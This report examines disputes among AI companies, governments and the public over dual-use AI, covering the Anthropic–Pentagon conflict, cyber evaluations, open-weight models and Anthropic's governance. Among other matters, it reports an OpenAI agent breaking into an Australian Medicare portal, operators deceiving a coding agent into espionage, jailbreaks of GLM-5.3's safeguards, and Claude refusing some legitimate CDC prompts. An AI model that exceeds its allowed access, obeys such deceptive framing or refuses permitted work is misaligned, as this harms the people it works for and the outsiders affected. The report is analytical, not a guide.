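# Who decides how dual-use AI is used: disputes among AI companies, governments and the public interest

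## What dual-use AI is and what kinds of dispute it causes

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence that can serve both civilian and military purposes, or both protective and harmful ones. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are all dual-use. These general-purpose models are trained on very large amounts of text and other data, and can attempt almost any task a person can put into words. Hospitals, banks and software firms use them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use them too, often the same model as civilian users or a closely related one.

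A small number of private firms build these models. Frontier companies are those that train models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the American firms at the center of most disputes. Each has a usage policy, a set of rules, usually contractual, on what customers may do with its models. Governments may want to use a model in ways the policy forbids, or may want it kept off the market, and the outcome may affect people who are neither customers nor officials. There is no settled procedure for resolving these disagreements. Most of the disputes on public record are American because the main companies and the court cases are.

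### Two meanings of "dual-use"

The term "dual-use" is well established in export control. The European Union's regulation applies it to items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. An annex lists the items that need authorization for export, grouped by product type, such as nuclear materials, electronics, sensors and lasers, and navigation equipment. License applicants must state who will receive the item, in which country and for what purpose, and a national authority grants or refuses the license.

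In the life sciences, "dual use" refers to legitimate research whose results somebody could use to cause harm, whether or not a military is involved. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the civil-military meaning from this one, which appears in the Fink Report, an American study of security risks in biological research. A US biosecurity board adopted the report's definition in 2007.

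AI policy inherited both senses. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no standard definition of "dual-use" for AI and drew on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later rescinded. That order described "dual-use foundation models" as performing well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and automating the search for weaknesses that a cyberattack could exploit. This description applies whether the user is military or civilian. Both senses matter because some disputes concern weapons and surveillance by the state, while others concern what any customer might do.

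### Why general-purpose AI fits the term badly

Export licensing applies to products, so an official can check a machine part and its buyer before the part leaves the country, and can refuse one shipment without stopping other trade. EU rules also cover some goods that are not on the control list, such as those meant for nuclear weapons or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. But applying these rules still depends on knowing the intended use before the sale, and a customer who subscribes to an AI model decides what to use it for afterwards, with each request.

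Claude, Anthropic's family of models, has been used for very different purposes. Businesses use it to write software. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked with high confidence to the Chinese state built an espionage campaign around the company's commercial coding agent (an agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the operators told the agent it was doing defensive security testing, then left it to do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organizations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. American forces used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the US strikes on Iran in March 2026, according to press accounts collected by the legal scholar Abiri (2026) in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Anthropic has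 acknowledged that the military version may be trained differently from the one it sells to the public, but writing code, breaking into networks and choosing targets all draw on the same general abilities.

In *The GPT Dilemma*, written at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) identifies where the attempt to separate civilian from military uses fails. Hickey borrows the idea of distinguishability from arms-control research, where it means how easily an outsider can tell a technology's civilian use from its military one, and looks for it at four points.

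- Inputs. Data, algorithms and computing power reveal little. Computers that run climate models can equally run simulations for military planning, though Hickey thinks computing power is the most promising of the three to watch.
- Capabilities. The more general the trained model, the less its abilities reveal. A model that helps diagnose patients could help sort casualties on a battlefield.
- Applications. A system tuned for commercial logistics adapts readily to military supply.
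- Deployment. Here somebody decides who gets access and on what terms, and both government regulation and company policy affect how clearly the uses separate.

Hickey's argument is conceptual, not based on measurements, and is mainly about the risk that states will misread each other's intentions. It also has a consequence for domestic disputes. If civilian and military uses become distinct mainly at deployment, whoever controls deployment, which for most leading models is a company, has a large say over the uses.

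Computer security is probably the hardest case, because looking for a flaw to repair it and looking for one to exploit it are the same work until the last step. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specifics, and that the concern appeared to be a way around Fable's safeguards. It described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. If this account, which comes from only one party, is right, no rule could have blocked the worrying request without also blocking a routine one. The shutdown also affected more people than the order covered, because Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones and so switched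 both models off for everybody.

### The contrast with nuclear and early computing technology

Earlier dual-use technologies raised similar questions, but the government had usually paid for them or owned them. The US Army funded ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government ownership of fissile material and the plants that produced it, and private firms entered the nuclear business later, under license. People still argued about the bomb, but government ownership settled who had authority over its use.

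*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) compares AI with railroads and nuclear technology by how widely each spreads and how much destruction it can cause. Railroads spread everywhere but had no destructive potential of their own, while nuclear technology had great destructive potential but stayed relatively secure under government control. AI both spreads widely and has the potential for serious destruction. Its military use is also harder to check. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that civilian and military nuclear programs share technology too, but inspectors can examine their buildings and flows of material. Civilian and military AI use the same models, training methods and hardware, so the paper judges a ban on military AI alone to be extremely difficult.

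In July 2025, Anthropic announced an agreement with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) worth up to $200 million, according to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026). *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the news outlet The Information that the company entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion over the eleven months to August 2026. The figures are not directly comparable, because many of the computing commitments extend years ahead. They still show that one military contract pays for only a small part of the technology, so a government in that position has to bargain with the company or compel it.

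### Three claims that collide

An AI company bases its claim to decide how its model is used on having built the model and on its freedom to set the terms of sale. It can also argue that it knows better than any customer where the model fails. The government bases its claim on its duty to defend the country and its authority to say what the law allows. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) interprets the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a contest over whether a private company may withhold its service from the state for uses the state has determined to be lawful. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* examines the dispute from the state's side and says the model had become important enough to the military that officials saw a vendor's safety limits as constraints on the state itself.

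Public safety is a third claim, and it has no advocate of its own in these negotiations. An elected government has much more right than a company to speak for the public, and national defense is part of public safety. But a government answers to its own citizens, while the models and weapons also affect people in other countries. Even its own citizens see little of how it uses AI for defense and national security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left both areas out of its survey for that reason. AI laws frequently exempt them, as the EU's AI Act does for systems built exclusively for military use. The rules that apply instead are often unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exist.

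Companies have an even weaker case, and some of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. In 2023 it asked a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to propose principles for an AI model. Abiri reports that roughly half of the result overlapped with the principles the company had written. Even a conscientious company therefore cannot assume that its list matches the public's, although people may have raised different matters rather than disagreed with the company's other principles. Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting government pressure harder than any other large AI company has, but still objects that the use of AI to pick bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO."

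### Four kinds of dispute

The disputes differ in who opposes whom, and they fall into four kinds.

In a dispute over a forbidden use, the government wants to use a model in a way the company's rules prohibit. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes," and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that can shut a supplier out of sensitive government systems.

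In a dispute over a blocked release, the government wants to stop a model or line of research that the company favors. The clearest example is the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic obeyed but objected that one narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

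Harm to outsiders differs because the people at risk may have no dealings with the company. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to parliamentary documents reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI had a record of the incident by August 12 and reported it on September 10 by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public.

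The remaining kind of dispute involves a company and a government that agree but do not disclose the terms to the public. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that in spring 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose." The full contract is classified.

Undisclosed agreements are easy to overlook because nobody involved has a reason to complain. Fortune (2026) listed OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon as having accepted terms similar to Google's, and only Anthropic as having refused. The one public fight is therefore weak evidence of how often the question of who decides how dual-use AI is used comes up.

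An episode can also involve more than one kind of dispute. After AI models exposed weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked companies to pause such work. The National Security Agency disputes that account, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI acknowledged "close consultation" with the government on what to disclose and when.

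### What adjudication requires

To adjudicate a dispute is to decide it by applying a rule, in place of letting the stronger party win. That takes four things:

1. a rule that the parties could have known beforehand;
2. someone entitled to apply it;
3. a way for each affected party to be heard;
4. a result that binds.

These are the tests for every mechanism that companies and governments now use, or that reformers have proposed.

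Without a rule, a company cannot know what it has done wrong or how to fix it. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the June order. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts."

A rule needs someone other than the interested party to apply it. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that Google said it remained committed to keeping AI out of domestic mass surveillance and out of autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making," so in practice the Pentagon decides whether it has kept to any limits the contract contains.

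People cannot object to something they do not know about. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Australian officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing twelve days after OpenAI's email. The government said that no personal information had been accessed, so the delay did little harm this time. The June order gave outsiders no better chance to object. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the two models without warning and, Woodward and Rogoyski add, without any remedy under their contracts.

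On binding results, Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the power to check from the power to stop. Independent evaluators can examine a frontier company's model and publish a warning, but at most companies they cannot halt anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues also distrust written powers alone, and want evidence that someone has used the power to stop or tested it under observation. Timing matters as much as authority, because a ruling that arrives after a missile strike, or after a dangerous method has spread, still binds the parties but is too late to protect anyone.

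Ordinary export licensing does fairly well by these standards. It has a published list, a national authority and a decision that the exporter must obey. Its weak point is the hearing, where the exporter puts its case but the people a buyer might watch have no part. This is true even though the EU rules require authorization for surveillance technology that a buyer is likely to use for repression.

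## How few companies control the most capable AI, and who depends on them

A company's refusal to supply a model matters only if the customer cannot get an equally good one elsewhere. In late 2026, about three companies, all American, offer the most capable AI. Customers who can accept models a few months behind have a much wider choice, including several models that anyone can download.

### Who trains frontier models, and on whose computers

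The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, its Capabilities Index. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied close behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows a similar ranking from a different index on September 1. The top four models in that ranking were closed, so customers can reach them only through a service the developer controls. The next four were open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them.

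Five developers lead in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers, in units equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Estimated use, thousands of H100 equivalents (90% range) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
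| OpenAI | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | 28.4% | 0.0809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | 25.8% | 0.0668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 (842–1,717) | 19.4% | 0.0377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 (606–1,638) | 16.3% | 0.0264 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615 (551–700) | 10.0% | 0.0101 |
| Total | 6,127 | 100% | 0.2219 |

The total of the last column is the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration. It is the sum of the squared shares:

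H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 when one company has the whole market and 1/n when n equal companies share it. Here it is about 0.222, so the computing is spread about as evenly as it would be among 4.5 equal companies (1 divided by 0.222). Antitrust agencies multiply the index by 10,000, which makes it 2,219, and the 2023 US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. That threshold means little in this case, because any five companies taken alone score at least 2,000. The calculation also leaves out Chinese developers and counts computing instead of sales. It does show that none of the five dominates the others. The wide ranges hardly affect this, since the index rises only to about 0.245 with Google DeepMind at the top of its range and the rest at their medians.

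Most of these developers do not own all the chips they use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google while competing with both. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. So the company that writes a model's usage policy often needs another company's machines, sometimes a direct rival's, to run the model.

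### How concentration becomes bargaining power

Bargaining power depends on what the other side would lose by walking away. Suppose a model is worth V to a government agency, the best alternative is worth A, and changing over would cost S. The agency does better by staying as long as the supplier's conditions cost it less than

V − A + S

In a hypothetical case where the preferred model is worth 100 to the agency, the alternative is worth 90 and the agency would lose 15 by switching, it will accept conditions that reduce the preferred model's value by up to 25. A company can insist on more when alternatives are scarcer or worse, or when switching is harder.

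The cost of training keeps alternatives scarce. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about seventeenfold in two years, and the company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* disputes that such spending protects the leaders for long. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 with a reported training cost of under $6 million. It also notes that OpenAI used less computing for the initial training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But these examples cover only the training of particular models. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs. The cost of a final run therefore leaves out most of the cost of working out how to train the model. Followers can avoid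 some of that expense, which probably helps explain why there are few leaders and more close followers.

The quality of the alternatives can change quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic was holding back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, and the White House was still negotiating for access. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had the model, but CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, did not. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering a competing product, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to federal, state and foreign governments. The chief AI officer of US Cyber Command told Axios that its operators were "very well set for what they need right now." Officials have reason to sound relaxed during negotiations, but the remark is consistent with the idea that a usable rival product limits what Anthropic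 can demand, even if Anthropic's model is better.

An AI model becomes harder to replace once a customer has integrated it. Engineers connect the model to the customer's data, staff build procedures around it, and security officials approve that model and no other. A customer who switches to another model has to repeat much of this work, a problem the Pentagon faced when it set out to remove Claude. Good public data on the cost of switching are scarce, so this is the least well measured part of the argument.

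Organizations with far less bargaining power than the Pentagon are now becoming dependent in the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes a program of subsidized access, training and technical support for those two groups, electric grid operators, local governments, nonprofits and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The funding lasts six months. It gives these organizations a defense they could not otherwise afford, but also builds OpenAI's products into their work. Unless OpenAI extends the subsidy, a water utility with no security budget may then depend on a supplier it cannot pay or easily replace.

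Outsiders also cannot always tell how valuable a company's best model is. In 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety framework. One criterion for that level is that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI presented the announcement as openness with the public. If it had kept quiet, governments and customers would have been negotiating with the company without knowing it might have such a model.

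### What one company's model did to a hardened network

Some of the best evidence about the AI capabilities a private company can hold comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, which contained a weak path for models to find, Zero Energy had no planted route and much stronger security. Its purpose was to test whether a model could find and exploit a way in by itself, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

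AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its simulations before. No model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended network, until April.

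The conditions favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests models on real software and hardware, reports more mixed results. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the firm's easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones.

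These limits matter a great deal for whether a stranger could use the public version to break into a well-run company, but less for what OpenAI itself could do, because it can run its own model without safeguards at a cost that is trivial for a firm of its size. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release, and published the results on December 1, about two weeks after OpenAI launched it. Until then, the public had OpenAI's own rating of the model as "Critical" but not the government's test results.

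### How long exclusive control lasts

One way to estimate how long an ability stays exclusive is to count the time between a closed model first showing it and an open-weight model doing as well on a comparable test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this with 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks, one of which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. A later test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), uses three newer networks with better security. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own comparisons. For general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days between release dates on a common index.

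| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| Newer simulated networks (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | about 5 months |
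| Overall ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Overall ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Overall ability (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

Closed developers have kept new hacking abilities to themselves for roughly four to seven months before open-weight models caught up. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI and AISI agree that GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag for the next version, GLM-5.3, at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range. The lag in overall ability varies more, from about two to six months.

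The gap is similar for one well-known ability, building sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and described it as the first model that could do this, according to Chmura (2026) in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the same kind of ability, though they work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and the two models may not be equally skilled. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The gap is just under five months if it is counted to the planned release of the weights.

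A single company's lead is much shorter than this. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic was therefore the only developer at that level for a few weeks at most, while closed developers as a group kept their lead for months. However, every figure in the table starts from the closed model's public appearance. Raschka points out that developers may reach the same level earlier with private models, so the real period of exclusive control is longer by the time the company keeps the model private.

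The lag may not stay the same. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring every generation of models with one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects the period when it was designed. AISI cautioned in July that its figures covered closed models only up to February, and it would not predict that open-weight models could repeat the bigger jumps of April. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up on harder tests with Mythos 5, which came after those jumps, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. If the lag of four to seven months holds again, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027.

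### What changes when a state can run its own model

Competition weakens a company's hold over a government customer. Several of Anthropic's rivals accepted Pentagon terms that Anthropic had refused, so the Pentagon lost only Claude's advantage over the next best model and had the trouble of switching. A company that insists on a restriction loses the business to one that doesn't, so this kind of competition favors the customer's wishes over everyone else's, including those of people outside the contract who would have wanted the restriction kept.

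Governments depend less on developers when they use open-weight models. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, "a government that holds the weights commands the capability on its own terms." The government copies the published parameters onto its own computers and runs the model there. The developer cannot see or refuse the government's requests, and cannot change or withdraw that copy of the model. The government can keep using the model if the developer goes bankrupt, and none of the developer's staff need security clearances. Running the model can also be cheap. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long run on its simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model is the weakest of the three on that test.

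In March 2026, the paper claimed that open models had already reached parity with closed ones for most tasks. That claim holds up better for routine work than at the frontier, where every measurement since has found that open models lag. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model can do tasks that would take less than about eight hours, and that open models reach the 8-to-12-hour range about four months after closed ones. A ministry that wants help with paperwork loses little by waiting for open models, but a military cyber unit might lose a good deal.

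The best open-weight model is Chinese, which is a further difficulty for the United States. By Raschka's count, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3, 2026 matched a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American agency that wants to stop relying on its vendors therefore gives up about six months of progress, or three if it is willing to run a Chinese model. It also still depends on a company's choice to publish. Nobody can take back the weights it already has, but the developer may keep the next model closed, and within a year the old one will be well behind.

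Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer refuse the model to anyone, including criminals and hostile states. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this risk with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish each security fix before the update reaches users. Working backwards from these fixes, the model built attacks on six recent releases. Its attack could read files and steal passwords from anyone who merely loaded a web page, and cost about $1,000 in computing.

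Safeguards inside an open-weight model do little to prevent this. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI could usually get it to comply by asking again a few times. Better training would not solve the problem because, as CAISI notes, anyone who runs the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well they resist clever prompts. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse and ban users, which nobody can do when a copy runs on a private computer.

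Defenders can use the same models as attackers, often for the same tasks, and it is not yet clear which side will benefit more. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took a wave of critical security flaws that came to light in October 2026 as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. But he also read reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now repairing software.

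Open weights leave much less for a court or regulator to decide. A company that controls access to its model can obey an order to cut off a customer or restore their access. Once the weights are public, the developer can do neither, so the decision to publish is the last one that anyone can usefully challenge. In the United States, developers still make that decision. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

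## How AI companies set limits on use, and who can change them

A company that keeps a model's weights private can limit what customers do with the model. It can train the model to refuse some requests, run software that detects and blocks them, and require customers to accept a usage policy. All of these limits apply to members of the public, whose requests pass through systems that the company controls or can monitor. The military's version of Claude ran on systems that Anthropic could not monitor, where the company's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare were only promises in a contract.

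### Training, monitoring and contract

The fullest public description of these layers comes from the lawsuit that Anthropic brought after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the company supplies its models, mostly using undisputed facts.

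Training changes the model itself. Developers reward the answers they want, including refusals, until the model gives them reliably. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, so every copy has it, even one with no connection to the company. But training produces tendencies rather than fixed rules, so models can still respond in ways their developers did not intend. The court notes that this risk grows when a model acts as an agent with little supervision.

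Monitoring software is separate from the model, so a company can change it without retraining the model. It works only if the company, or someone acting for it, can see the traffic.

Nothing in the system enforces a usage policy. Customers promise not to use Claude for "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready," and Anthropic can respond to a breach only after discovering it.

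Technical limits can also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Such refusals are one reason to make a separate version for government.

That version is Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The Pentagon began using it in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

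| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model and can replace it with a new one | Anthropic trains the model before delivery and cannot alter it afterwards |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Software records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them and the software cannot intervene |
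| Contract | General usage policy | Fewer restrictions, but bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it hands over the model. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behavior with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to feedback. Once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it off. It also cannot send an update as an ordinary software firm would, because a changed Claude is a newly trained model that has to replace the old one completely. The court therefore called the Pentagon's usage policy "a purely contractual limit." The same facts later weakened the Pentagon's theory that Anthropic might sabotage its own product.

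If an analyst gave Claude Gov the phone records of millions of Americans and asked it to pick out people worth watching, the model might refuse. If it complied, any risk scores would go into a record that Anthropic cannot open, and the company would learn of the breach of its limits only if somebody told it. Anthropic could then complain, sue or, as probably its strongest remaining power, decline to supply the next model, though the customer would keep a working copy of the current one.

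One episode in the court record suggests how such news might spread. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. The record does not show what worried the executive. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

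The two bans are also narrow. By January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Amodei wrote in February that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. On an ordinary reading, a strike that a person approves is not autonomous warfare, even if Claude helped identify the target, as it reportedly did in Iran. A strike on a mistaken target may be a disaster, or even a crime, without breaching Anthropic's policy.

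### Who can change the rules at Anthropic

The company that writes a usage policy can also rewrite it, so how long a restriction lasts depends partly on who controls the company. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before selling shares to the public. The filing describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

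The duty leaves directors much freedom. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports experts' view that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Anthropic (2026) has started an annual *Public Benefit Report*, but it is a self-assessment. Under the Delaware statute, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and in a listed company they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors owe no enforceable duty to other people the company affects. Someone who suspects that the government is using Claude to watch them, or who lives near the target of a strike, therefore cannot sue under the statute unless they also own enough shares.

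Anthropic created another body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with places for five trustees, to hold the company to its purpose. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of management and investors, and said they hold no equity. Through a special class of stock, they can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees answer mainly to one another. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

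Anthropic's seven co-founders have the decisive vote on the other three directors because they jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if a majority of the co-founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders. Large investors have little influence over the board. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of the company, but Zinner notes that their shares carry no vote on general matters.

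The trust's majority has been weaker in practice than on paper. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blog post from early October, one of the trust's four board seats was empty before the share sale. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Others can also override the trust. Under its original terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust under the new arrangement, and thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise, along with national security,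 public policy and social enterprise.

None of this gives the trustees a direct say over what customers may do with Claude. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but according to Popular AI, the registration statement denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees choose directors, and the directors supervise the executives, who decide with their staff how to train and deploy the model. If that is right, management could change the usage policy unless the board stepped in.

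The trustees do have a direct role in one kind of safety decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its framework for judging whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final judgment on the company's risk assessments and the plans that follow from them. But both the board and the trust must approve the risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risks other companies' models already pose. The extra check is sensible because every company in a race can make that claim. But a model judged safe enough to release under this policy can still be used for a purpose that the usage policy forbids.

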